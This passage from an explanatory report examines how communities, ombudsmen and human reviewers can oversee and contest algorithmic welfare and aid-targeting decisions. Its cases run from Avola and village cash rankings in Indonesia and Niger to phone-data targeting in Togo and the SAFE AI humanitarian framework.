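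The journalists found out more because they made a public records request and the city cooperated, giving them the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The work took eight months, and few applicants could attempt anything similar. Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

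De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (August 2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined how much people whose job is to protect citizens can learn from a register entry. They chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. Unlike Smart Check, it applies written legal rules and does not learn from past cases. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints against the city, and two advisers from civil society organisations.

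The researchers drew a map of Avola and the people and rules around it, based mainly on the register entry. In three-hour workshops, six of the participants then each marked what was missing or unclear on the map. The researchers combined the six maps and analysed the result with a method from safety engineering. This method involves identifying a loss to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal, and working out which people and checks are supposed to prevent it and how each could fail.

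Their analysis follows a claimant whose data are out of date. Avola recommends refusing the claim, and the caseworker, who is supposed to catch such errors, agrees. The register stresses that caseworkers make the final decision, but one participant noted that it cannot show the conditions they work under. They may be short of time, for instance, or have to write a justification whenever they disagree with the tool.

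A claimant's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If the municipality handles each complaint separately, nobody notices that many people have the same problem, and the developers never correct it. If the claimant then turns to the ombudsman, the ombudsman will want to know how the software applies the law, but the municipality's human rights assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them. Civil society groups could go to court, but they would struggle to find evidence because the municipality did not track error rates. The municipality wrote in its assessment that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

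The researchers did not observe these possible failures, and they found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the exercise revealed gaps in the register. The entry had only "Yes" for the human rights and data protection assessments, with no details of who had carried them out, when, or with what results. It also left out most of the ways to complain outside the municipality. Participants could request documents under freedom of information law, but they thought few ordinary claimants would manage this.

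The two staff members from the ombudsman's office doubted that a better map would solve the problem. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and both were more interested in what happens to a citizen than in how the system works. No claimants took part in the study. De Troya and colleagues argue that ombudsmen, journalists and civil society groups are better placed to use technical information on claimants' behalf. Relying on these groups is realistic for a system as complex as Avola, but they also need to hear from claimants to know which failures matter most.

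### Communities in the Loop in Austin

Austin, Texas, has tried to involve far more people. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers, describes Communities in the Loop, a project that the organisation Measure ran with the city and the Austin AI Alliance. About 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026 to discuss how the city should oversee AI. Measure turned their views into public briefs, which the organisers say directly informed recommendations for the city's AI policy.

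Austin's consultation reached more people than Amsterdam's, but in somewhat less depth. Amsterdam's council had up to 15 members, who spent several meetings on one model and could get the city to change the model's variables. The Austin residents discussed general policy, where the effect of any comment is harder to trace. But they could influence rules for systems the city had not yet chosen, before officials had a project to defend.

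Styles and colleagues call the Austin residents who took part "cogovernors", but the residents made recommendations and had no power to block a system. Styles and colleagues do not report that the city has paused or changed any system because of what residents said. The organisers' own theory sets a higher standard, under which the people closest to a harm are involved early enough, are believed by institutions, and can pause or redirect a system. Without that power, according to the theory, their questioning becomes symbolic. Amsterdam's council was close to the harm and spoke up early, but it could not pause the system.

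## Cash aid chosen by villagers or by a scoring formula

The recipients' council in Amsterdam and the residents in Austin could advise on a system but not stop it. Some villages in Indonesia and Niger have had more power. In two large experiments, they chose which households would receive cash, while in other villages a formula determined the recipients. Researchers could compare how accurate each method was and how well people accepted the result.

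### How a formula estimates poverty

In rich countries, officials can usually check a claimant's income against official records. In poorer countries, most people work informally and nobody records their earnings, so governments often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits a visitor can see or ask about, such as its roof, livestock and size. A formula of this kind produced the score that kept Mariam's family off the payment list.

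Statisticians build the test from an earlier survey of household consumption. They weight each trait by how strongly it is associated with consumption per person. Officials then record the same traits for every household in the programme area and add up the weights to get each household's score. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes an Indonesian test that used 49 traits and weighted them separately for each district. On average, it explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption, so many families were much poorer or richer than their scores indicated.

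An invented example with real weights shows how this happens. Wati lives in the Indonesian district of Bone with her husband and two children. They have their own toilet and a gas stove. Her husband injured his back two months ago and cannot work, so the family now lives on 250,000 rupiah per person a month. The four people next door cook with firewood and have no toilet of their own, but they have work and live on 350,000 rupiah each. Suppose the two families are the same in every other trait. The weights that Alatas and colleagues list for Bone give these results:

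| | Wati's family | Family next door |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own toilet | +0.103 | 0 |
| Cooks without firewood | +0.229 | 0 |
| Four people | −0.772 | −0.772 |
| Total for these traits | −0.440 | −0.772 |
| Actual consumption per person | 250,000 | 350,000 |

The score is the logarithm of predicted consumption. Wati's family scores 0.332 higher than the family next door, so the formula predicts that it consumes 1.39 times as much per person (e^0.332). It actually consumes 29 percent less. If there is money for only one of them, the family next door gets it. The poverty line in the Indonesian experiment averaged about 320,000 rupiah, so the formula would have excluded a poor family and included one that was not poor.

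Every entry in Wati's record is correct, so letting her check it would not help. The toilet and stove date from when the family was better off, and the formula does not account for a recent injury. If her husband died, the drop from four household members to three would by itself raise the family's predicted consumption per person by 16 percent, because smaller families usually have more for each member.

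### Three ways to choose in Indonesia

In 2005 and again in 2008, Indonesia's government paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households, chosen using lists from neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money in the first round went to households that were not poor and that 47 percent of poor households got nothing. People protested, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

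Alatas and colleagues worked with the government to test three methods of choosing recipients, randomly assigning one to each of 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces. Neighbourhoods averaged 54 households, and the government decided in advance how many in each would receive money, about 30 percent overall. Each chosen household got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, or slightly more than a day's wage.

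- **Formula (209 neighbourhoods).** Officials surveyed every household and paid those with the lowest scores.
- **Community ranking (214).** Residents met and ranked all the households from richest to poorest. The government promised not to interfere with the ranking.
- **Mix (217).** Residents held the same meeting, but officials then surveyed the lowest-ranked households and the formula determined which of them got the money.

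At the meeting, residents first spent 15 minutes discussing what distinguished poor households from wealthier ones. The facilitator then hung a string across the room, held up cards with the names of two households and asked which was better off. Residents placed the remaining cards along the string one at a time. At the end, the facilitator read out the ranking so that people could correct it. On average, 45 percent of households attended and the ranking took an hour and 40 minutes.

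Beforehand, a survey company had measured the consumption of a sample of households. The researchers counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line got nothing or one above it got the money. The table adds the researchers' estimated differences to the averages in the formula neighbourhoods.

| | Formula | Community ranking | Mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
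| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Residents who said a poor household was missing | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Administrative cost per neighbourhood | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The community ranking made more errors than the formula, but mostly with households near the poverty line, and it identified the very poorest about as well. Alatas and colleagues calculated that larger monthly payments would have reduced poverty by about the same amount under any of the methods. The formula might have done better if it had also decided how many households to pay in each neighbourhood. But even the formula missed 52 percent of poor households, which is a far bigger problem than the difference in accuracy between the methods.

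People were much happier with the community ranking than with the scoring formula. They made fewer complaints about it on anonymous comment cards, and in private interviews they named fewer households missing from the list. This makes it less likely that they complained less only because they did not want to criticise their neighbours.

Combining the villagers' ranking with the formula cost the most and was no more accurate than the ranking alone. Neighbourhood heads preferred the combination to the formula and heard fewer complaints, but the residents interviewed, all in Central Java, were no more satisfied than those in formula neighbourhoods. As in Amsterdam, people gave their views but somebody else made the decision.

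### What villagers meant by poor

Villagers may have made more errors because they had a different idea of poverty. Before the experiment, the researchers asked residents to rank some neighbours privately and place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They compared these answers with the final rankings, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

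| Final ranking compared with | Formula | Community ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| People's views of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The meetings therefore relied less on consumption and more on what residents believed about one another and themselves. This was probably not because residents didn't know how much their neighbours consumed, since their private rankings of one another contained information about consumption that the formula lacked.

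Residents seem to have considered a family's ability to support itself as well as its current consumption. At the meetings, they ranked widows as poorer than other people with the same consumption, while the formula made no such adjustment. They ranked families with ties to local leaders as richer, perhaps because such families could get help in a crisis. They did not penalize families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol, and they showed no sign of discriminating against ethnic minorities.

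When neighbours ranked households privately, they also rated those with a disabled or seriously ill member as poorer, but the rankings made at meetings did not clearly show this pattern. Wati's neighbours might know about her husband's injury but not take it into account in a public discussion.

Tiredness may also have caused errors. The researchers shuffled the cards and found that the first household was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be wrongly classified than the last, though the difference could be due to chance.

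The purpose of the aid determines whether the villagers' extra errors were errors at all. A government that wants to raise consumption among the people who consume least has reason to prefer the formula. Alatas and colleagues doubt that such a small difference justifies overruling a community's own view of who is poor.

### Do local leaders favour their own families?

Critics of community selection usually object that powerful people will give the money to their relatives. To test this, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. These small groups made no more errors than people at the open meetings. Across the community rankings, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money than under the formula.

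Residents were also just as satisfied when only a few leaders had attended, so high satisfaction is not good evidence of broad participation. They seem to have valued having the decision made locally, or the resulting list, more than taking part themselves.

But leaders had little reason to cheat when only $3 was at stake. A government programme in Niger paid about $20 a month for two years, or $480 in total. In *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2018) randomly assigned 318 villages to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula designed to find households short of food.

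In the community villages, residents formed three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders and one mixed committee of other residents. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the results. Compared with similar households, members' households were 14 percentage points more likely to win a place in the leaders' ranking and 20 points more likely in the mixed committee's ranking. The women's committee showed no significant favouritism. Averaging reduced the overall advantage to 8 points, and members' relatives gained no clear advantage.

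Each committee on its own was also more likely to wrongly leave out households that few other villagers knew, but averaging the three rankings removed this problem. The problem could be harder to solve in a camp or a town full of newly displaced families, where all three committees might be unfamiliar with the same people.

### Why villagers in Niger preferred a formula

In Niger, community selection was less accurate than the proxy means test. About 85 percent of the households it selected were below the national poverty line, compared with 93 percent of those the test selected. The share among all households was also about 85 percent, so by this measure community selection did no better than a lottery. The committees did, however, choose households with fewer assets, less livestock and smaller food stocks than the ones they left out.

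Satisfaction was high with all three methods, but people who received nothing were less likely to want community selection used again than either formula. Yet those in proxy means test villages more often said that money had gone to a household that was not poor. In the later journal version, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) suggest that manipulation and gaps in local knowledge help explain the result. Almost half of the people they surveyed thought committee members might try to benefit themselves. People may also find it easier to accept a formula's mistake than a refusal from neighbours who selected themselves.

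The more shocks households reported, such as droughts, floods or illness, the more likely the proxy means test was to wrongly exclude them compared with the committees. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems*, a simulation with data from Niger, found that proxy means tests were better at identifying lasting poverty than household economy analysis, a method common among aid agencies, but worse at identifying temporary food shortages.

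### Can a refused family object to its neighbours?

Community selection gives people power as a group, but a refused household may still have nowhere to appeal. In Indonesia, anyone at the meeting could object when the facilitator read out the ranking. Staff later posted the list publicly with a comment box beside it, but the list was already final, so people could record their dissatisfaction but their comments did not start a review.

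In Niger, every village held a public meeting to check the list of selected households, whichever method had produced it. These meetings approved more than 99 percent of the households. Premand and Schnitzer do not take this as proof that people agreed, because field staff reported that villagers tended not to challenge a list in public. Someone who objects may have to say in front of a neighbour that the neighbour does not deserve the money.

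The people who choose also come under pressure. In Burkina Faso, local committees selected the poorest residents for free health care. *The unintended consequences of combining equity measures with performance-based financing* quotes a health worker who regretted taking part because people came to the house every morning to ask about a new list. Some committee members made false promises to calm people, or said "the community" had made the choice. A refused family could then find it as hard to tell who was responsible as if a computer had made the decision.

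Selecting aid recipients can also harm the wider community. Premand and Schnitzer cite research by Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah, who found that an Indonesian programme combining community selection with a proxy means test increased crime and weakened social ties.

### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

Togo launched its emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020. Village meetings and home visits were impractical because the government wanted to avoid personal contact during the pandemic, and it had no register of poor households. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations listed in the voter register. When it later expanded the programme to rural areas, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and with researchers, who describe the targeting method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian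 aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

1. The government selected the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, using wealth estimates from satellite images.
2. A phone survey asked 8,915 people about their possessions and living conditions, and a short proxy means test estimated their consumption.
3. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of phone use went with low estimates. It used hundreds of measures, including where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money.
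4. The model estimated the consumption of other phone users, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimates. It had enough money for 29 percent of the people who registered.

Aiken and colleagues then compared methods by the share of the poorest 29 percent each would have missed. The second column gives results for a simulated national programme.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
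|---|---:|---:|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural expansion, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. The figures for the 100 cantons use a proxy means test to measure poverty, so they show how well one estimate matched another. The proxy means test did best in the national figures, which use measured consumption, but Togo could not have used it without first surveying the population.

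The model also lost nearly all of its advantage over selecting by area when it and the phone records were about 18 months old.

### What a rejected applicant in Togo could do

People applied by dialling a code and answering a few questions on a basic phone. Aiken and colleagues do not describe any explanation or appeal for those the model rejected, though the programme may have offered one. Applicants would have learned little from a score alone, because it depended on so many aspects of their phone use. They would also have struggled to contest a score based on details such as how many calls they made at night.

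The rule that put farm workers first would have been much easier to contest than the phone model. Anyone could understand it, and applicants could check it. A farmer whom the voter register listed as a trader, for example, could have asked for a correction. But in the 100 cantons, this rule would have missed 59 percent of the poorest people, while the phone model missed 53 percent. There was also not enough money for all the farm workers, so some would have lost out in a lottery.

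Some mistakes would have been easy to correct. About 27 percent of registrations came from SIM cards with no recorded use in the preceding months, so the model could not score them. Some people had probably bought a new card or registered with a spare one. Helpline staff could have asked them for the number they normally used.

Many others never got as far as a decision. In the 2018–19 survey, only 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. Only about 40 percent of eligible voters tried to register, and 28 percent of those who tried failed. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only for households with phone records. As in Brazil, an appeal against a refusal would not have helped people who could not apply.

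### Paying quickly and letting neighbours correct the list

Community selection can be quick and can cost less than a formula. In Indonesia it cost $110 per neighbourhood, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula. The difference was smaller in Niger, where community selection cost $5.40 per household and the formula cost $6.80. But organisers need several days to arrange a meeting, and people must be able to gather safely. Programmes that use phone records can reach people sooner if phone companies cooperate and a recent survey exists.

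An agency could use both methods. Alatas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reversing the order of the Indonesian mix, so that a formula selects most recipients first and the community then adds very poor households that it missed. With money for 100 families, for example, an agency could pay 85 immediately and leave 15 places for residents to fill within two weeks. Wati's neighbours could then report the injury that the formula had missed, and Mariam's could report her husband's death, without having to argue that another family should lose its payment.

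Families would still compete for the 15 places, and one on bad terms with its neighbours might miss out. Niger's experience supports using several separate committees and barring members from ranking their own households. A refused family would also need someone outside the village who could review its case and order a payment from a small reserve kept for this purpose.

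## The SAFE AI framework for giving communities in crisis a say over AI in aid

The villagers in Indonesia and Niger helped decide who received cash, but governments and researchers had already chosen the selection method. Under the SAFE AI framework, people would get a say earlier, while an aid agency is still considering whether to use AI. CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory developed the framework with funding from the British government. It is voluntary and free to use.

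Version 1.1 of *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) set out the detailed rules in May. According to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, version 1.2 replaced it in August. The new version has the same four stages, three levels of risk and central record, though individual rules may have changed.

### An old duty that agencies have often neglected

The aid sector has long recognised that it should be accountable to affected people. Those who depend on aid cannot vote out an agency's managers or get the same help elsewhere. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN agencies and other large aid organisations, has committed to informing people, involving them in decisions and responding to their feedback. Many agencies run complaint lines and survey families after handing out aid.

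McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have often fallen short, and cite research that blames tokenism and the lack of consequences for breaking promises. They see no reason to expect new technology to make the same staff listen better. Even so, they tell agencies to extend their existing complaint lines and meetings to cover AI. McElhinney considers separate mechanisms unrealistic when budgets are shrinking. Using existing channels saves money, but it would not help much at an agency that already leaves complaints unanswered. Under the framework, such an agency should fix its complaint system before going further with AI.

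The framework also draws on fieldwork in Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. In December 2024, local facilitators and the organisation FilmAid Kenya held group discussions with 193 people. One participant said they should be involved in decisions "because we refugees are the ones affected". The researchers learned that agencies had sometimes consulted people and then ignored them. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle to real participation was unequal power between aid givers and recipients, not a lack of knowledge about AI.

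The framework is based on the rights to know about, understand and contest automated decisions. McElhinney and colleagues extend these rights to people who never use the system, such as a refugee whose data pass through several agencies. The rights are also collective, so if two agencies in one camp use AI, for example, residents have a right to know whether both meet the same standard.

### How much of the framework applies

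The framework sorts uses of AI into three tiers, so that an agency does not have to hold village meetings before using AI to summarise staff notes.

| Tier | Typical use | Role of the community | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | Little direct involvement | 1–2 days |
| 2 | Shapes decisions such as targeting, with human oversight | Some co-design | 1–2 weeks |
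| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Full co-design, which is mandatory | Varies |

In co-design, the people affected share in decisions about a system. In ordinary consultation they give their views and the designers decide.

A model that ranks flooded households for cash could fall into either of the upper tiers. It directly affects access to aid, which suggests tier 3. But if an officer approves the list, the agency could argue that the model only informs a human decision and belongs in tier 2. The officer's approval could then reduce what the agency owes the families, much as adding an official removes safeguards under Britain's Article 22C.

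Under the framework, agencies should choose the higher tier when in doubt, which limits this risk. The framework also calls for full community engagement whenever a system influences access to assistance. But agencies still assign the tier themselves, so a manager who wants to save time has some room to choose the lower one.

### A flood model from the first idea to the first payment

Suppose the agency in Mariam's district had followed the framework in the year before the flood and put its ranking model in tier 3. Each stage would end with a decision gate, a formal check where the agency decides whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop. The team that builds the model should not also approve its launch.

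In the first stage, the agency defines the problem without mentioning AI. It asks residents what went wrong after earlier floods, so that they are free to prefer something other than a model. They might say that the lists took too long, or that the agency should pay every family in the worst-hit villages. The agency then checks for six conditions, and should not proceed if it finds one it cannot fix. These include people having no way to challenge a result, nobody being clearly responsible, and urgency or pressure from donors being the main reason for using AI.

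A human in the loop has no role at this stage because there is no output to review. The officer who later approves the list can add or remove names, but cannot decide that the district would be better off without a ranking.

If the residents accept a model, they help design it over several meetings in the second stage. They might ask the agency to confirm at registration who in the family still earns money. They can also set red lines, such as a ban on using phone records. At the second gate, the agency must show evidence that residents influenced the design.

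An officer might contribute to the design only by agreeing how the approval step will work. In *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) also say that in tier 3 the model should only make recommendations, and staff should have to examine each one and write a short reason for accepting or overriding it. The framework thus keeps a human in the loop and also involves the community. At two minutes a family, checking eleven thousand families would take one officer about nine weeks, so the agency would need a team.

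In the third stage, the agency buys or builds the model and tests it. Any contract with a supplier should let the agency have the system audited, delay updates and keep records detailed enough to investigate mistakes. Affected people must take part in the testing, which must include tests in the languages they speak.

For example, the agency could randomly choose 100 of the families that the model would leave out and show each its own record. Suppose eight find that theirs lists an earner who has died or moved away. If the model would leave out 9,000 families, about 720 could have the same error, though because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 300 to 1,400. An officer who compared the 100 results with the survey would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the survey. Under the framework, the families' finding counts as evidence at the third gate, where it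 can block the launch.

The fourth stage covers the launch and everything after it. The agency first publishes a Transparency Card, a detailed record of the model's purpose, risks, data, test results and the people responsible for it. A frontline worker should be able to share the card with a resident during an ordinary conversation. The agency also tells residents, through channels they already use, what the model does and does not do, how to challenge a decision and who is accountable. Staff must be ready to handle complaints from the first day.

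### What Mariam could do after a refusal

Mariam would know from the announcement that a model ranks families, and she would know where to complain. She could then report her husband's death. If staff recognise that the model's output has harmed her, they must log an incident and tell the responsible manager within 24 hours. The agency should protect her from further harm before it finishes investigating, if possible by reversing the decision.

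Repeated complaints should lead the agency to review the whole model. The individual appeals in Brazil and Australia were not linked to such reviews. If hundreds of families reported the same error, the agency could ask every family again about its earners, including those that had not complained.

It is less certain how quickly Mariam herself would get an answer. The 24-hour limit applies to reporting an incident, not to resolving it, and ordinary complaints go through the agency's existing procedure. The agency must formally review a model like this one at least every three months, so she could have only one payment left by the time of the review. An incident or a wave of complaints should prompt an earlier review, but only if someone at the agency notices the pattern.

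### Can the community stop the model?

McElhinney and colleagues refer to the community's "rights to consultation and veto", and explain the veto most fully in their accompanying guidance. The guidance says that communities need to be able to trigger a review at a decision gate, "including the authority to require the system to pause or stop". It also assumes that the agency is willing to abandon a system if either side concludes that it is no longer appropriate. In tier 3, an agency that cannot give people real influence over whether and how a system operates should not launch it. This would give communities much more power than Amsterdam's council, which could only advise.

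Other rules leave the decision with the agency. When monitoring reveals a problem after launch, a senior manager "holds decision-making authority for all outcome types", which include continuing, pausing and shutting down. McElhinney and colleagues also let the agency define how much control the community has, and reserve some decisions for itself if it discloses this and gives reasons. Residents of one district could therefore have a veto while those in the next could only ask for a review.

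The guidance also does not make clear who would use the veto. It mentions community representatives, advisory boards and governance committees, but not how many people must object or how they should vote. If the agency refuses to pause, people should have a way to escalate the dispute. The guidance suggests independent oversight or an audit of the co-design process, but does not identify an outside body that could overrule the agency.

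Suppose two weeks after the launch, 300 families complain that the model has counted earners who are dead or missing. A panel of residents votes to pause the model. The manager replies that a pause would delay money for 11,000 families. Both have a good argument, and the framework does not determine whose decision stands.

The agency and the residents could have agreed in advance how many votes a pause requires, how long it lasts and who outside the agency settles the dispute. They would also have needed a way to keep paying people during a pause. Under the framework, agencies should explain what alternative is available when they pause a system that people depend on. In this case, the agency could continue paying families already on the list and use a reserve for those with a credible complaint. Otherwise, the panel could not stop the model without also stopping payments, and few residents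 would dare to vote for that.

### Where human reviewers may be enough

Some AI systems in aid produce background information but make no decisions about particular families. *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson, July 2026) describes one such system, GANNET SituationHub, run by the organisation Data Friendly Space. It retrieves passages from a selected set of documents, and a language model uses them to summarise a crisis. Human analysts check the summaries and have the final say.

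After an earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the tool took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed the propaganda during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space staff excluded it from the analysis. In another case, the tool cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon. It also combined information about Gaza and the West Bank, which obscured how severe conditions in Gaza were. Staff corrected this by reconfiguring the tool to work with smaller administrative areas.

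Having a human in the loop worked in these cases because the reviewers knew the politics and geography of the places concerned and could compare the summaries with other sources. Allegheny's call workers had a similar advantage when they opened the original records behind a faulty score. Residents might have spotted some of the same errors, but an agency cannot call a village meeting every time it updates a summary. In Myanmar, residents could also put themselves in danger by denouncing a government source.

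However, the account comes from the organisation that runs the tool and does not estimate how many errors reviewers missed. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that reviewers can become passive and accept a fluent summary too readily. Someone caught the propaganda after it had entered the tool's analysis.

They recommend closer review for summaries that directly inform where aid goes. Analysts and technical staff make the corrections, often with local and national aid workers. The account does not describe a way for residents to report errors. A family in Gaza would probably never learn that a summary had understated its needs, even if the summary influenced how much aid arrived. Publishing the summaries in local languages with a contact address would let residents report errors without delaying the analysts' work.

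### What is possible in a sudden emergency

The framework sets no fixed time for tier 3, which would include the flood model, but McElhinney and colleagues cite an industry estimate that a thorough independent assessment of an AI system takes six weeks. If the agency began on the day of the flood, this assessment alone would take more than a third of the four months in which it had planned to pay families. The agency would also need time to build the model and meet with residents.

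McElhinney and colleagues say the framework is particularly suited to crises where aid operations are already running. They suggest agencies use it to prepare for sudden disasters. In a district that floods regularly, an agency could use the dry season to hold the meetings, agree on the red lines and test the model. The quick measures they offer, such as an AI policy and a list of dos and don'ts for staff, are useful but would not let residents judge a ranking model.

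Under the framework, a natural disaster or a large change in the population is a reason to reassess a model immediately, because its data may no longer be accurate. Mariam's outdated record shows why this is sensible. But after the flood, even a well-prepared agency would have to do this while roads were under water and members of the residents' panel were scattered among relatives and shelters. Choosing substitutes in advance and agreeing on how to reach everyone by phone or radio would help.

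An agency without a prepared model should probably not start building one in the first weeks. It could pay every family in the worst-flooded villages, which would give some money to better-off households but avoid the need to rank families. If it cannot afford that, refusing to use AI can also do harm. In rural Togo, simpler rules for choosing recipients missed more of the poorest people than a model based on phone records did.

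### Who speaks for the community?

Most residents will not sit on a panel, and those who do may have different interests from the rest. Under the guidance, agencies should find participants through local organisations, community groups and leaders, look for marginalised people, and regularly check who is missing. Agencies should consider people who are affected by the system but take no part in its design.

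This leaves the agency and local leaders with a lot of influence over who participates. Leaders might choose their friends, and an agency might prefer people who are easy to work with. Using several separate groups, as in Niger, would reduce this risk.

How representative a panel needs to be depends on what it does. Three people are enough to tell the agency that metal roofs are cheap in the district, and the agency can check whether they are right. A panel that decides whether widows should rank above large families is choosing between its neighbours' interests, so it needs a much better claim to speak for them. So does a panel that can stop the model. The guidance does not make this distinction, but an agency could, for example, let any resident report an error but allow only a panel elected by residents to stop the model.

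### Can people criticise an agency that feeds them?

People who depend on an agency for food or money may fear losing it if they complain. McElhinney and colleagues recognise that participants may face threats, surveillance or reprisals. They recommend assessing these dangers with local partners before any meeting, letting people comment under a false name or through someone they trust, and arranging emergency or legal support.

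Anyone can report anonymously that the model counts earners who have died, because the agency can investigate without knowing who reported it. But Mariam has to give her name to get her own payment, so she would be safer if the person handling her complaint did not work for the team that distributes the money.

Fear also makes silence hard to interpret. Villagers in Niger seemed reluctant to challenge a list in public, so the agency should not assume that everyone approves of the flood model if nobody objects at a village meeting. Private interviews by an outside organisation would give the agency better evidence.

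People who depend on aid may also be unable to consent freely. The framework says agencies should refuse AI if it disproportionately affects people who cannot opt out, unless they can reduce the problem. Few hungry families could realistically opt out of an aid agency's system. The agency could let them ask for a manual assessment without losing their chance of a payment, but it would have to show that people who chose this were not paid later or less often than others.

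### Unpaid work and participation without power

Residents who attend meetings lose time they could spend earning money or repairing their homes. McElhinney and colleagues say agencies should pay them. They use the term "participation washing" for both co-design that relies on unpaid work and consultation that gives people no real authority.

Paying residents need not be expensive. Fifteen panel members at $10 a day each for ten days would cost $1,500. But members may hesitate to oppose a project that pays them. To reduce this pressure, the agency could promise at the start to pay the full amount even if the panel rejects the model at its first meeting.

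A lack of power is harder to fix. McElhinney and colleagues admit that genuine co-design is rare in the sector. They want agencies to state publicly which decisions are open to the community. This would at least let residents judge whether a meeting is worth attending, and make it harder for an agency to claim it is sharing control when it is only asking for advice. An agency could still open only minor decisions, such as the wording of a text message.

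The Kakuma discussions also depended on the trust FilmAid Kenya had built over years of work in the camp. An agency that first arrives after a disaster to consult people about an AI model lacks that trust, and would do better to work through an organisation that has it.

### Who would pay for the checks?

One thorough assessment costs £100,000 to £150,000 by the industry estimate, which McElhinney and colleagues say most aid organisations could not afford on their own. For a programme that pays eleven thousand families, that is about £9 to £14 per family. For one that pays a thousand, it is £100 to £150, which might do more good as cash. Even £9 is more than the programme in Niger spent on selecting each household by formula.

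The guidance offers cheaper options for tier 2. An agency could combine the supplier's own test results with a small internal test and a review by another agency or a university. For tier 3, the guidance calls for independent verification. A small organisation may therefore have good reason to choose a simpler method, such as a village ranking, which requires no assessment of AI software.

In the longer term, the framework's developers want to create a shared service that would check systems for the whole sector, free for organisations in poorer countries. This would spread the cost, but it depends on the same donors whose cuts have put agencies under pressure to save money with AI.

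### Rules that nobody has to follow

The framework is not binding, and agencies that follow it receive no certificate. For now, agencies approve and monitor their own systems. In their companion report on the governance gap, McElhinney and colleagues argue that even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims. They point out that outside inspectors help certify aircraft and that new drugs need independent clinical review. CDAC Network describes this kind of independent assurance as the next step for aid.

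Donors could use their grants to get agencies to follow the rules sooner. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that donors ask for a description of the AI system and its risk tier before approving a grant, then check the safeguards at each later stage. If an agency ignores signs of harm, a donor could withhold further money. A senior official in the British foreign ministry, which funded the framework, calls on other donors to adopt it. But pooled funds, which combine money from several donors and often reach local organisations, currently have no conditions on AI.

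Enforcement by donors would give agencies a strong reason to comply, but it would not give residents the power that donors have. A donor may be satisfied with complete documents even if the families on the panel think nobody listened to them. To avoid this, the donor could speak to panel members without the agency present before releasing the next payment.

Independent checks could also protect agencies more than the people they serve. McElhinney and colleagues count it as an advantage that, after a failure, people would ask an agency "Did you follow the standard?" instead of "Why did you do this?" Protecting staff who took proper care from unfair blame is reasonable. But Green's warning about human oversight also applies to standards, because a formal safeguard can make a dubious system look acceptable. A family that the model wrongly left out still needs to know why and, above all, needs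 to receive the money it was due.

CDAC Network does not name any organisation that has applied the framework. McElhinney and colleagues invite agencies to adopt it, record their decisions and share the evidence. The Kakuma discussions, held before the framework was published, help explain why refugees want a say, but they do not show whether the framework's gates and cards reduce wrongful refusals or speed up corrections. Published Transparency Cards could begin to provide that evidence, especially if they recorded how many people complained, how long they waited and whether residents had ever stopped a model the agency wanted to keep.
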